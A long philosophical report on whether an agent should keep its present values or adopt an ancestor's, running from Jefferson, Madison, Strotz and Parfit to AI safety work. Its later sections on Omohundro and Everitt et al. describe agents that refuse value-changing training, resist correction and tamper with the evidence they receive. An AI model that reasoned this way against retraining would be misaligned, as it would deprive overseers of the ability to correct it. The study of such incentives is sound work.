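# Whether an agent should adopt the preferences of a distant ancestor or keep its current values

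## The question, an example and the terms it needs

An agent's past shapes its values. A fifty-year-old wants things she learned to want through her upbringing, work and bereavement. A religious order or a nation lives by priorities that earlier members chose, sometimes for reasons their successors no longer share. In this report, an "ancestor" is an earlier stage of the same agent or lineage, whether a younger self or a remote forebear, whose choices helped produce the present agent and whose mind worked differently. When the ancestor would have wanted the world to go differently from how the present agent wants it to go, two questions arise. Does the present agent have any reason to act on the ancestor's ranking of outcomes? And could it be right to judge that its own present morality is a mistake it should undo?

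Political philosophers have dealt with parts of this problem when arguing about the dead, bioethicists when considering the care of patients whose minds have changed, and decision theorists when studying agents whose preferences change. Much of their apparent disagreement arises because they do not always mean the same thing by "following" an ancestor.

### One lineage and three options

Suppose a very long-lived agent once cared about everyone equally. It then lived among one people for many years and came to care mostly about them, and only slightly about outsiders. (In a variant, the early self narrowed its concern on purpose, which turns out to matter.) The agent now controls a large store of grain and has three options. It can open the store to everyone on equal terms, as its early self would have done (Restore), reserve it for its own group (Keep), or feed its own group first in bad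 years and share the rest (Compromise).

| Option | Worth to the ancestor | Worth to the present self |
|---|---|---|
| Restore | 10 | 0 |
| Keep | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 |

A zero here means that the option is the worst of the three for that self, not that it has no value.

Each column contains a preference ordering, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes as the ordering of options generated by an agent's preferences between any two of them. The ancestor's ordering is Restore, Compromise, Keep, and the present self's is the reverse. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the usual formal requirements. The ordering should be transitive, so that an agent who prefers Restore to Compromise and Compromise to Keep also prefers Restore to Keep. It should also be complete, so that for any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent.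 They doubt that real agents meet the second requirement, since someone choosing a film from a streaming service is unlikely to have a view on every pair of titles. The doubt is more serious for a distant ancestor, who may never have conceived of the options its successor faces. An agent that tries to follow the ancestor's preferences will have to fill the gaps, and may well fill them with its present values.

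An ordering ranks the options but doesn't show how far apart they are. Compromise would be in the middle of both columns whether it was nearly as good as the best option or barely better than the worst. A utility function adds that information by assigning numbers to outcomes, so that an agent can compare gambles as well as sure things. The 7 in the ancestor's column means that the ancestor would be indifferent between getting Compromise for certain and taking a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of Restore and a 30 per cent chance of Keep. This comparison uses expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the two selves tossed a fair coin between Restore and Keep, the expected utility for each would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.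 Both rate Compromise above 5, so both prefer it to the toss.

That last result requires no comparison between the selves, because each uses only its own column. Adding the columns does require one. The sums are 10 for Restore, 10 for Keep and 14 for Compromise, so Compromise appears best. But the unit of a utility scale is a convention. If the ancestor's numbers were multiplied by 100, it would still make exactly the same choices, but the sums would become 1,000 for Restore, 10 for Keep and 707 for Compromise, putting Restore first. Putting both selves on one scale therefore assumes that the distance between best and worst matters equally for each, a significant assumption that their choices alone do not establish.

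### Changing beliefs and changing values

The ancestor's preferences over actions depend on what it believes as well as on what it wants. For a second calculation, with new numbers, suppose the early self is deciding whether to send a wagon of grain to the next valley. Before any news arrives, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a shortage there. This is its prior, the probability it assigns before taking a given body of evidence into account. It values grain delivered in a shortage at 10, grain held back when there is no shortage at 4, and the other two outcomes at 0. Sending the grain has an expected utility of 2 and holding it has 3.2, so the early self holds it. Then a messenger reports a failed harvest, and the early self raises the probability of a shortage to 90 per cent. The expected utility of sending is now 9 and that of holding is 0.4, so it sends the wagon, although what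 it ultimately wants has not changed.

Suppose the present self hears the same messenger and reaches the same probability of 90 per cent. If it places no value on feeding that valley, sending the grain has an expected utility of 0 and holding it has 0.4, so it keeps the grain at home. This is value change, a change in what an agent ultimately wants. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the distinction with everyday examples. Someone who hopes to fill a gap in the literature may come to want to write a particular book after learning that no such book exists. A child who wanted to be a firefighter and now prefers to work as a tax accountant may simply want something else.

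This difference affects what it means to follow an ancestor. A successor who copied the early self's decision from before the messenger came would hold the wagon back, acting on an outdated belief. A successor who applied the early self's values to present information would send it. The second seems closer to what anyone would mean by respecting the ancestor's wishes, though it already requires judging which parts of the ancestor's mind to carry forward.

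Some researchers, especially economists, have treated preferences as given, and Strohmaier and Messerli take seriously the possibility that every apparent change of preference is only a change in information. If that were true of the invented lineage, the ancestor would agree with its successor once it knew everything the successor knows, and there would be little left to discuss. The example therefore stipulates that the two selves rank the options in opposite orders even when they have the same information.

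Real cases are harder to classify because one event can both inform an agent and change its values. An agent that learns outsiders burned a village may also stop caring whether outsiders go hungry. The fact gives the agent a reason to post guards, but it is much less clear that it gives the agent a reason to care less about hungry children in the next valley. It may have caused that change without justifying it.

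### Four ways of following an ancestor

The online essay *What we owe the past* argues that people have obligations to the dead and to their own earlier selves. One reader complained that it ran together three arguments: that past people may have been right where we are wrong, that their wishes may matter in themselves, and that a custom of respecting past wishes may lead later people to respect ours. The complaint is fair, and the discussion of promises below the essay adds a point that none of the three fully covers. In the grain store example, it helps to separate evidence, claims, commitments and adoption.

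The present self might treat the ancestor's view as evidence. Perhaps the ancestor saw something about the suffering of strangers that long affection for one people now obscures. The present self should then give the ancestor's ranking only as much weight as the ancestor's apparent reliability warrants. Jay, a commenter on the essay, treats what he thought at twenty this way and gives it no moral weight of its own. Another commenter would discount a past self's views, comparing a past self to a friend who refuses to update on anything learned since. Evidence could lead the present self to any of the three options. If it leads to Restore, the present self now thinks Restore is better, and the second column of the table no longer describes it.

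Honouring the ancestor's wishes as a claim is different, because the claim still holds if the present self concludes that the ancestor was wrong. The present self might think equal concern a plain error and still choose Compromise, giving up 3 on its own scale so that the ancestor's wishes fare better than they would under Keep. People dispute whether this benefits anyone, since no present choice can improve past experiences. But preference theories of well-being count a wish as satisfied if what the person wanted happens, even if that person never knows. The commenter who made this point against the objection finds such theories implausible. The appeal to a custom of respect avoids the difficulty, but the present self would then be acting to protect its own future influence, and the reader who listed that reason doubted that honouring the past was the best way to do it.

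Jay makes an exception for commitments, because they attach to something the ancestor did. He has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give part of one's income to charity, and he regards it as lifelong so that it can bind a future self whose values have changed. He proposes that the later self should break the pledge only if the earlier self would not have signed it had it understood what the later self understands.

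A commitment can even conflict with the ancestor's own ranking. If the early self, needing labour to build the granary, promised its neighbours that the grain would always be theirs, honouring that promise means choosing Keep, which the ancestor ranks last. A similar conflict arises if the early self deliberately narrowed its concern because it thought a guardian devoted to one people would do more good overall. Respecting that decision suggests leaving the successor's values alone, but the ancestor still ranks Restore first. An agent trying to do what the ancestor wanted therefore needs to know which of the ancestor's wants is meant.

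Adoption is the strongest option because the present self replaces its own ranking with the ancestor's. In the example, it ignores its own scores and chooses Restore, which the ancestor scores at 10, against 7 and 0 for the alternatives. It need not think the ancestor wiser or be bound by a promise, and it would apply the same ranking to the next decision after the grain store. Adoption could take two forms. In deference, the present self acts on the ancestor's ranking, as a trustee does, while still wanting something else. In the other form, it changes itself until it wants what the ancestor wanted. An argument that the ancestor's view is good evidence, or that its wishes deserve some weight, is not enough to justify either.

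### What the present self could do about its values

Choosing what to do with the grain settles one decision, but a policy towards one's values also covers all the later ones, and agents with different policies can make the same choice now. An agent that freezes its values prevents them from changing further, so it picks Keep now and makes sure that every later self would do the same. An agent that lets its values go on changing may also pick Keep now, but it accepts that a later self might open the store or come to care about even fewer people. Rewinding means restoring the values that the lineage held before some earlier change, here equal concern, and it leads to Restore. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai (2011) could not decide between freezing and rewinding. Compromise takes both rankings into account. *Choosing for changing selves I*, by the philosopher Pettigrew, treats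 a person as a collective of selves with different values, which is a natural setting for compromise.

An agent can combine these policies. Rewinding doesn't prevent later changes, so an agent that restored equal concern and then lived another century among one people might return to the values it had before rewinding. To keep the restored values, it would have to freeze them as well. It would also need a reason to stop at this ancestor, which presumably had ancestors of its own.

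### By what standard could a morality be a mistake?

Keep is the best option and rewinding would be a disaster by the present self's values, while the narrowing of concern was the disaster by the ancestor's. Such conflict is expected when two rankings disagree, so it isn't enough to show that the present morality is a *mistake*.

Sometimes the agent's own lasting concerns supply a standard for judging its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* concentrates on agents who remain answerable to large-scale, ongoing concerns that their separate choices serve badly. It sets aside agents so fragmented by transformation that they have no such concerns left. A person who values her health and smokes can see her error by a standard she already holds. If the early and present selves share some deeper aim, such as acting fairly, the present self might similarly find that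 reserving the grain betrays that aim. If they share no such aim, the present self can't find an error this way.

Another possibility is that it matters how the change came about. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) asks whether the former values of people with dementia still bear on their interests. In one of his examples, Mr. Amato once thought privacy essential to a dignified life and now walks half-dressed around his care home without minding. In another, Ms. Bell used to care a great deal about keeping heirlooms in the family and now enjoys giving them to neighbours. On what Franklin-Hall calls the Presentist Model, values that a person can no longer care about have no bearing on her interests now. On the Status Model, which he finds in Ronald Dworkin and Agnieszka Jaworska, only her present outlook counts while she can still value or care about things in the relevant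 way, and her former values count only after she loses that capacity. He finds this puzzling because if past attitudes have any force, it is unclear why they don't normally count, and if they have none, it is unclear why they should start to count when the capacity is lost.

Franklin-Hall's own answer depends on whether the person can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can, and has given the value up, she has revised it and it no longer represents her view. If she cannot, she has merely lost it, and it still counts as her last authentic judgment. In the grain store example, the present self has revised its ancestor's morality if it understands the case for caring about everyone equally and rejects it. If affection for one people has destroyed its ability to understand that case, it has lost something instead. The analogy is loose because he is concerned with what is good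 for a single person, leaves open what others should do all things considered, and writes about minds in decline, whereas a lineage may have grown more capable as its values changed.

Finally, there may be moral truths that hold regardless of what any stage of the lineage wants. If so, the present self could be wrong by a standard outside both columns, but so could the ancestor. The example can be reversed, with an early self that cared only for its own people and a successor that cares about everyone. The numbers in the table can stay the same, but Restore now means shutting strangers out. Critics of *What we owe the past* make this point when they note how many past people condemned homosexuality. A reader who favoured Restore in the original example but rejects it in the reversed one was probably favouring impartial concern, whichever self held it first.

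## Whether past wishes bind the present: arguments from 1789 to 1984

### Jefferson and Madison on what the living owe

In September 1789, while France was drafting a constitution, Jefferson argued in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* that one generation has no right to bind another. He took it to be self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", usufruct being the legal right to use a property and take what it yields without owning it. A man's claim to his land therefore ends when he dies. His heirs or creditors take it only because the laws of their society let them, and he has no natural right to make his successors pay his debts. If he could, Jefferson reasoned, he might consume several generations' worth of the land's produce in his own lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead.

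To extend this to whole societies, Jefferson imagined a generation who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he used a mortality table to calculate how long it takes half the adults alive at any moment to die. He got 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19. After that, he thought, a public debt, law or constitution has outlasted the majority who made it, and anyone who enforces it does so by force, without any right to. He argued that a power of repeal was no substitute, because factions and bribery can keep a law in place after most living people have stopped wanting it.

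If an earlier self counts as dead, Jefferson's argument implies that its commands no longer bind the present self. The argument doesn't rule out a weaker reason to consider what the earlier self wanted. Jefferson accepted that France might keep paying its existing debt for reasons of honour or expediency.

Madison replied the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He argued that if nature gives the earth to the living, it gives them only the earth in its natural state. The dead made the improvements, and people who benefit from them take on a charge, which they can meet only by carrying out "the will of the dead accompanying the improvements". One of his examples was a debt incurred to repel a conquest, whose evils would have passed down through many generations. He added that the living should owe no more than the dead advanced, and admitted that few of the burdens nations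 inherit would meet even that test.

Suppose the ancestor in the grain store example built a granary that saves 300 sacks a year from rotting, and left instructions to send 100 of them to the next valley. By Madison's principle, the successor should send the 100 sacks, because the instruction came with the benefit and requires fewer sacks than the granary saves. If the instruction called for 400 sacks, the successor would owe at most 300. If the ancestor left no instruction with the granary but ranked equal sharing above everything else, the principle would not require the successor to act on that ranking. Madison's argument therefore supports repayment and, up to the value of the benefit, carrying out a particular instruction. It does not support deference, because the ancestor's preference ordering covers every later decision, with no limit on what the successor might have to give up to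 follow it.

Even the case for repayment is open to doubt, because the living never asked for the improvements. A commenter on Austin Chen's essay *What we owe the past* makes consent the test. Heirs have not agreed to the terms of a will, but they can refuse the money, and if they take it they accept the reasonable requests attached to it. An agent can't refuse its upbringing. It may also think the ancestor's influence harmed it, and so see nothing to repay. Pettigrew's later claim that an earlier self's wishes deserve some weight because of its sacrifices faces a similar difficulty.

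Some later readers apply Madison's argument more widely than he did. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, a video in which the law professor Ilan Wurman summarises the exchange, counts the Constitution among the improvements that put the living in debt. Madison applied this argument from benefit to debts and other laws that a legislature cannot revoke. He objected to expiring constitutions on practical grounds: frequent revision would deprive a government of the respect that comes with age, breed factions and risk a period with no government. He thought that people accept established constitutions and laws by tacit assent, which others may infer when nobody openly dissents. But the living give that assent, so a successor that openly rejects its ancestor's values has withheld it.

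### Strotz's planner

The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found a similar conflict within a single life. He studied a person who plans his spending over many years and keeps reconsidering the plan. The person has correct expectations about his future means and desires, so new information plays no part. At time τ, he values a plan by adding up the following quantity over every date t:

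λ(t − τ) × u(C(t), t)

Here C(t) is what he consumes at date t, u is the utility he gets from it at that date, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September. He may look forward to it because that day is his birthday, which is part of u, or because the day is close, which is part of λ. As the day gets closer, λ changes but u does not.

That shift can overturn a plan. In an invented example, suppose the person gives a weight of 1 to the present, 0.6 to a year from now and 0.5 to two years from now, and can have either a treat that gives 10 units of enjoyment next year or one that gives 15 the year after. Today the earlier treat is worth 6 to him and the later one 7.5, so he plans to wait. When next year comes, the earlier treat is worth 10 and the later one 9, so he takes the earlier one. If the weights had been 1, 0.7 and 0.49, he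 would have kept to the plan, because the later treat would have been worth more both at first (7.35 against 7) and a year later (10.5 against 10). Strotz showed that such a planner is sure to confirm his earlier plans only if the weights fall at a constant rate, so that λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k.

Strotz described three ways of living with the problem. Someone who doesn't notice it keeps making plans and abandoning them, and Strotz called such a person a spendthrift. Someone who does notice it can bind himself in advance. Strotz admitted to taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest from being paid sooner. If binding isn't feasible, the person can discard every plan he knows he won't follow and choose the best of the rest.

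None of Strotz's three cases requires a later self to defer to an earlier one. The spendthrift does what seems best to him at the time. A person who binds himself in advance favors his earlier preferences, but his later self complies because the other options have been removed or penalized. A person who plans around his later self treats his own expected disobedience as a constraint, like his budget. Strotz also wrote that keeping to a plan merely because it once looked best is not rational if it no longer does.

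Strotz was less sure which wishes other people should honour when, for example, someone sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it. He thought the usual answer, to let the person decide, had no meaning here because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He tentatively suggested trusting a person's present judgement about how much to save starting a couple of years from now. This gives an earlier self authority over a later one because the earlier self is further from the temptation. An ancestor deciding about matters it cared strongly about would not have that advantage.

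Some philosophers have tried to show that the later self has its own reason to keep an earlier resolution. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) examines David Gauthier's attempt, using the example of a coffee break. Before the break, a woman would rather watch one episode of a television show than none, and would rather watch none than two. After the first episode, she prefers two to one and one to none. Later her original ranking returns. Under Gauthier's test, she should keep her resolution to stop at one if doing so leaves her at least as well off as if she had never made it. Without the resolution, she would have foreseen giving in and watched nothing. Even when tempted, she prefers one episode to none, so by this test she should stop.

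The manuscript's objection is that the viewer's preferences are supposed to be the standard for judging strategies, and they have changed. The strategy that ends with two episodes is best by her ranking when she chooses, so Gauthier hasn't shown that keeping the resolution serves her best. This objection is even stronger for a lineage. The viewer at least returns to her first ranking after the break and may wish she had stopped, but a successor whose concern has narrowed permanently will never look back from the ancestor's point of view.

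### Parfit on desires that have passed

Strotz's planner still wants the later treat but gives it less weight than the nearer one. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considered people who stop wanting something altogether. He argued against the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person has most reason to do whatever would make his own life go best as a whole. On one version, a life goes better the more the person's desires are fulfilled. Its defenders hold that it matters whose desire it is but not when the person has it, so a desire he will have in twenty years counts as much as one he has today. Parfit asked whether the desires the person had twenty years ago also count as much.

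A person can ignore many past desires once they have gone, because they were what Parfit calls conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises, for example, may want this only if he still feels like swimming then. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his wish will fade. Desires about what happens after one's death are the clearest case, because a person who expects no afterlife knows he will no longer have them by then.

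Suppose that for fifty years a man's two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he help save it. He pays regularly into a preservation fund, and he wants both things to happen even if he later stops wanting them. Then he develops a new passion and no longer cares about the city. If past desires count as much as present ones, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, he seems bound to keep paying. If the old desire and the new passion each have a strength of 10, again an invented figure, multiplying by duration gives 500 for fifty years of the old desire and 50 for the five remaining years of the new passion. A defender of the theory may then have to say that it would be irrational for him to stop, even though he has no desire to contribute and never will again.

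The defender could reply that the man changed his mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit accepts that people can usually ignore a desire they lost by rejecting the ideal behind it, unless they regard the change as corruption. But he points out that the same reasoning applies to the future. In an example he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values risk, spontaneity and strong emotions, and expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. The Self-interest Theory tells him to give those future values equal weight now, although he thinks them worthless. Parfit finds this indefensible. He concludes that when a desire depends on an ideal or a moral belief, a rational agent must give priority to the ideals and beliefs he accepts now.

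The exception for corruption matters most to an agent that suspects its own morality is a mistake. Parfit imagines someone who assumes that he grows less wise with age and therefore puts more trust in what he used to value. If he really accepts this, Parfit says, he still believes what he used to believe, even if he cares about it less. By the same reasoning, a successor that thinks its values have been corrupted already shares the ancestor's belief, so it can act on its own view without deferring. If it trusted the ancestor's judgement in general but didn't know what the ancestor thought about a particular question, it would have reason to find out, though it would then be using the ancestor's view as evidence.

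A more modest agent might wonder why its present values should be more reliable than its earlier ones. Parfit found this doubt somewhat persuasive but saw that it also applies to other people's values. If it is arrogant to favour my present values over those I held at twenty, it is also arrogant to favour them over the values of other people who are just as likely to be right. An agent with this humility would give the ancestor's view some weight, but it would give as much weight to the views of equally reliable strangers.

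In Parfit's example of the poet, the narrator's desire changes but his ideals do not. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, even if he later came to want something else. He no longer wants this. He thinks poetry as worthwhile as ever, but no one can care strongly about everything worthwhile, and he now cares about other things. A Self-interest Theorist who insists that timing is irrelevant must say that the old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now, and Parfit expects most readers to find this hard to believe. A theorist who agrees with those readers has admitted that it can matter when a person has a desire, and needs some other explanation of why future desires should count as much as present ones.

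This dilemma applies to one theory of self-interest and relies on what readers find credible. Parfit has not refuted someone who thinks the former would-be poet has at least a weak reason to write. The example is also a poor guide to moral change. A man can give up poetry without acting against anything he believes. But a successor that has stopped caring about outsiders may still believe that they matter equally, and it would then act against its own moral belief if it closed the grain store to them. That belief gives it a reason to open the store, even if no ancestor ever shared it.

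Phillip Bricker, like Parfit, worked on this problem in the period, asking in *Prudence* (1980) how a prudent person should choose when her preferences change over time. Anyone who answers by considering her whole life must decide how to treat the preferences she no longer has. Dale Dorsey, in *Prudence and Past Selves* (2018), argued that people can still benefit their past selves and that familiar theories of prudence have trouble accommodating this. If he is right, the man who keeps paying for Venice may be benefiting his younger self. The old desire would then have a claim that he could weigh against everything he wants now, but he would have no reason to let his younger self make his other decisions. Because prudence concerns a person's own life, the argument would need a further step to cover a distant ancestor.

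### The Russian and his wife

In another of Parfit's cases, a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman expects to inherit land and, as a socialist, intends to give it to the peasants. Because he worries that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age he does ask, and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

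Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him, whatever the promise said. Parfit gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. So the wife needs some explanation of why her husband cannot release her. She believes that she made her promise to the young man, that he regarded his ideals as essential to who he was, and that losing them replaced him with a later self, so the man who could have released her no longer exists. She might instead have taken his change of mind as a sign that he can no longer make well-considered judgements, as can happen with addiction, but Parfit supposes that she does not.

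Parfit anticipates the objection that people could escape their obligations by talking of past selves. A bank robber could say that only his past self committed this morning's robbery. Parfit answers that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, but other people can recognise an insincere claim. The wife is sincere, because the young man is the one she loves.

On this one matter, the wife follows the wishes of the young man her husband once was over her husband's present wishes, because she gave her word. Her husband made no such promise, so he doesn't share her reason. If he is a new self, he has even less reason of his own to obey the young man, who is now like a stranger to him. Dividing a life into successive selves can therefore strengthen an earlier self's claim on other people while weakening its claim on the later self.

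Her reason also doesn't depend on whether the young man's ideals were good. He could have been a reactionary who feared becoming generous with age and made her promise never to let him give the land away. Anyone who admires the wife in Parfit's version but would want her to relent in this one is relying on a view about what should happen to the land.

### Advance directives and weekly Mass

Advance directives, in which people say how doctors should treat them if they lose the ability to decide, can force families and hospitals to choose between a patient's earlier wishes and her present ones. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to enjoy her days. He asked what her carers should do if she had signed a directive, while still competent, refusing life-saving treatment in that condition. Dworkin distinguished a person's interest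 in pleasant experiences from her "critical interests", which concern what makes her life as a whole a good one. Margo could no longer form a view about her critical interests, so he thought her carers should follow her earlier view, even if that meant letting her die while she was enjoying her life.

Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that people who sign such directives may know little about what living with dementia will be like, and can't reconsider once they have it. She also argued that many people care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin supposed. She wanted carers to give more protection to the patient's present interests.

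Dworkin's argument depends on Margo's incapacity, as does the Status Model that Franklin-Hall finds in his work, so it gives an ancestor no authority over a successor that can still think the question through. Dresser's point about ignorance applies more widely, because an ancestor, too, may have ranked outcomes with little idea of what its successor's life would be like.

Austin Chen, by contrast, thinks that a competent adult has obligations to his own earlier self. At 17 he received the Catholic sacrament of Confirmation, which committed him to attending Mass every Sunday for life. At 27 his relationship with the church had become more complicated, but he still went about 95 to 98 per cent of the time. He went partly because he got something out of Mass and partly because he wanted his 37-year-old self to take his present commitments seriously. But he also wrote that ignoring his younger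 self's values would be "a kind of murder", because it would erase what remained of that person.

When an early reader called this too strong, Chen answered that we are dying all the time anyway, as our values change. That weakens his case, because if every change of values is a death, so are the changes he welcomes, and it is unclear what is especially wrong with neglecting a 17-year-old's values. His practical advice is more modest than the word "murder" suggests. He says the obligation is not infinite and recommends looking for small ways to honour a past self, such as an hour a week, though the 27-year-old still decides what counts as small.

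Chen's other main example is a conservationist who leaves a trust fund to save rainforests. Her grandchildren care only about cuteness, and they spend the money on wiping out every species except puppies, pandas and a few others. One commenter objected that readers already sympathise with the conservationist, and that the example stops working if the two sets of desires are swapped. Chen replied that he had chosen the grandchildren's values partly because they seem strange, as present views on gay marriage might seem to people in the past. That may explain why an ancestor would be dismayed, but it doesn't give the descendants a reason to do what the ancestor wanted.

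The commenters also disagreed about when a later self may break an earlier self's promise. One described a man who vows at 20 to donate monthly to a charity that installs play pumps, then learns at 30 that the charity does harm. His younger self wanted to make the world better and would not have made the vow if he had known, so breaking it serves his original aim. Another commenter argued more generally that if you now think it a good idea to break a promise to your past self, the reasons that convinced you would have convinced your past self too.

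Chen doubted it was that simple. Suppose he promised himself last week that he would go to the gym, and today he feels lazy. His lazy self may be sure that last week's self would agree to let him off, but it is hardly a neutral judge. The charity case is more convincing because the man can point to a fact his younger self didn't know. The grain store example has no such fact, since the two selves would disagree even if they knew all the same things. The commenter who proposed the test saw a similar problem for whole societies, whose values may change because the people who held the old ones died, not because anyone persuaded them. A successor whose values changed that way can't claim that its ancestor would have agreed.

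## Why agents protect their present values: arguments from 2008 to 2020

### Omohundro's argument

Strotz's planner and Parfit's young Russian both expect to want something different later, and both take steps against it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any capable agent has a reason to do the same. He was thinking of machines that can rewrite their own software, but he assumed only that an agent has goals and chooses the actions that seem most likely to achieve them.

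For such an agent, changing its goals is one more action to evaluate. It evaluates the change by its present goal because it hasn't yet adopted the new one. It expects that a successor with a different goal would put its time and resources into that goal. The present goal would usually fare worse, so the agent refuses the change and tries to stop anyone else from making it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them.

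Suppose the present self in the grain store example could take training that would restore its equal concern for everyone. If it declines, it will choose Keep, which it now scores at 10. If it accepts, it will choose Restore, which it now scores at 0. The self it would become scores Restore at 10, but the present self is making the decision, so it declines.

In this argument, the agent protects its values because a self that has them is the best means of getting what it wants, whether or not it loves those values or thinks them correct. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies similar reasoning to copies. It holds that a system with many copies would usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of theirs. The agent would also welcome changes that made it better at pursuing its goals without altering them,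 such as a faster way of learning.

Omohundro called this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, and he allowed three exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own utility function, such as wanting the stored function to have the value zero. It might delete a part of the function that takes up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use. Or it might give itself a taste for costly revenge and let a potential attacker see this, to deter an attack.

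Even when an agent changes its goal, as in the case of revenge, it decides by its old one. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an agent that wants to maximise the number of paperclips and is ordered to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It works out that obeying would lead to more paperclips than refusing, so it rewrites its goal. Similarly, suppose neighbours could somehow verify what the present self valued, and threatened to burn the grain store unless it came to care about them. The present self might then have reason to broaden its concern, which would make it more like its ancestor, though the ancestor's wishes would have played no part in the decision.

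An agent can't set its values aside while it decides which values to have. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent with no motivations would have no reason to do anything, including learn. The agent has to choose using some set of values, and most sets would lead it to prevent any further update to them.

### What the formal result requires

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues put Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model and looked for cases where it fails. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also chooses either the policy (its rule for selecting actions) or the utility function it will use at the next step. The environment then returns an observation. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make almost any change to itself at any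 time.

The agents in the model differ in how they calculate the value of a choice. A hedonistic agent adds up the following quantity over the present step and every later step k:

γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁(hₖ)

Here hₖ is what has happened in the world up to step k, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The function uₖ₊₁ is the utility function that the agent will have by then, so a hedonistic agent cares about how satisfied its future selves will be by their own standards. The other two agents use the utility function they have when they choose:

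γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ(hₖ)

Ignorant and realistic agents differ in how they predict hₖ. An ignorant agent assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions, even if it is about to replace that policy. A realistic agent predicts its later actions from the policy it will have then.

An invented case shows the difference. Suppose the present self expects ten more harvests and weights them equally. It thinks it can guard its grain from outsiders well enough to average 8 a year on its own scale. It can also take a drug that will make it perfectly content, at 10 a year, whatever happens to the grain. Once content, it would stop guarding the store and outsiders would take an equal share, an outcome it now scores at 0.

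| Agent | Value of refusing the drug | Value of taking it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 80 | 100 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | 80 | 80 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 80 | 0 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent judges later harvests by the contentment the drug will give it. The ignorant agent judges them by its present values but assumes it will go on guarding the store, so the drug seems to make no difference. Only the realistic agent both foresees losing the grain and cares about the loss.

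Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that earns rewards through a text interface and discovers a command for resetting its own utility function. A hedonistic agent resets the function so that every outcome has the maximum value. A realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that it would then play worse chess. It might still tamper with the program that reports the state of the board, because their result covers changes to the agent but not to the evidence it receives.

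Both conditions are necessary. The result about hedonistic agents holds even if they correctly predict how the change will affect their behaviour, so foresight alone doesn't protect an agent's goals. Using the current utility function isn't enough either, because an ignorant agent may damage itself without expecting any loss. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent meets both conditions, every policy it adopts will do as well by its first utility function as its first policy would have done. They argue that, at each step, an agent that chooses optimally won't adopt a policy that would do worse after any observation that has a chance of occurring, because adopting it would lower the expected value of the agent's choice.

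"Harmless" in this result means harmless according to the first utility function. Everitt and colleagues assume that this function captures what the agent's designers want, and acknowledge that if it doesn't, the agent will resist correction. They add that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns may modify itself to stop learning, which is a case of freezing.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes simulations of an agent in a toy universe that could take an action to change its reward function, which serves as its utility function. The agent never took the action when the new function would have led its successor to make materially different choices, and it was indifferent when the choices would have been the same. It also had an incentive to block physical processes that would corrupt the function if it did nothing. Similarly, if an ancestor foresaw that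 a century among one people would narrow its concern, it would have reason to travel more or live somewhere else.

Most real ancestors did not have this much foresight or control. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) restates the result under three assumptions: the agent evaluates future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how self-modification will affect its later policy, and its utility function doesn't itself favour change. Some common kinds of learning program violate the first or second assumption. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) notes that Everitt and colleagues also assume perfect optimisation and perfect knowledge of the environment, and analyses agents that lack one or the other.

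If every stage of a lineage had been a realistic agent in full control of its values, those values would have changed very little. When they have changed a great deal, an earlier stage probably failed to foresee the change, could not prevent it, or approved of it. The ancestor that narrowed its concern on purpose approved. An ancestor that valued being shaped by the people around it might also have approved, at least of the process.

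### A reason to resist the change and none to reverse it

Before its years among one people, the ancestor could have compared keeping its equal concern, which would lead to Restore, with losing it, which would lead to Keep. It would have scored these 10 and 0, so it had reason to prevent the change. The present self likewise scores keeping its narrow concern at 10 and going back at 0, so it has an equally good reason to stay as it is. Which set of values came first makes no difference to either calculation.

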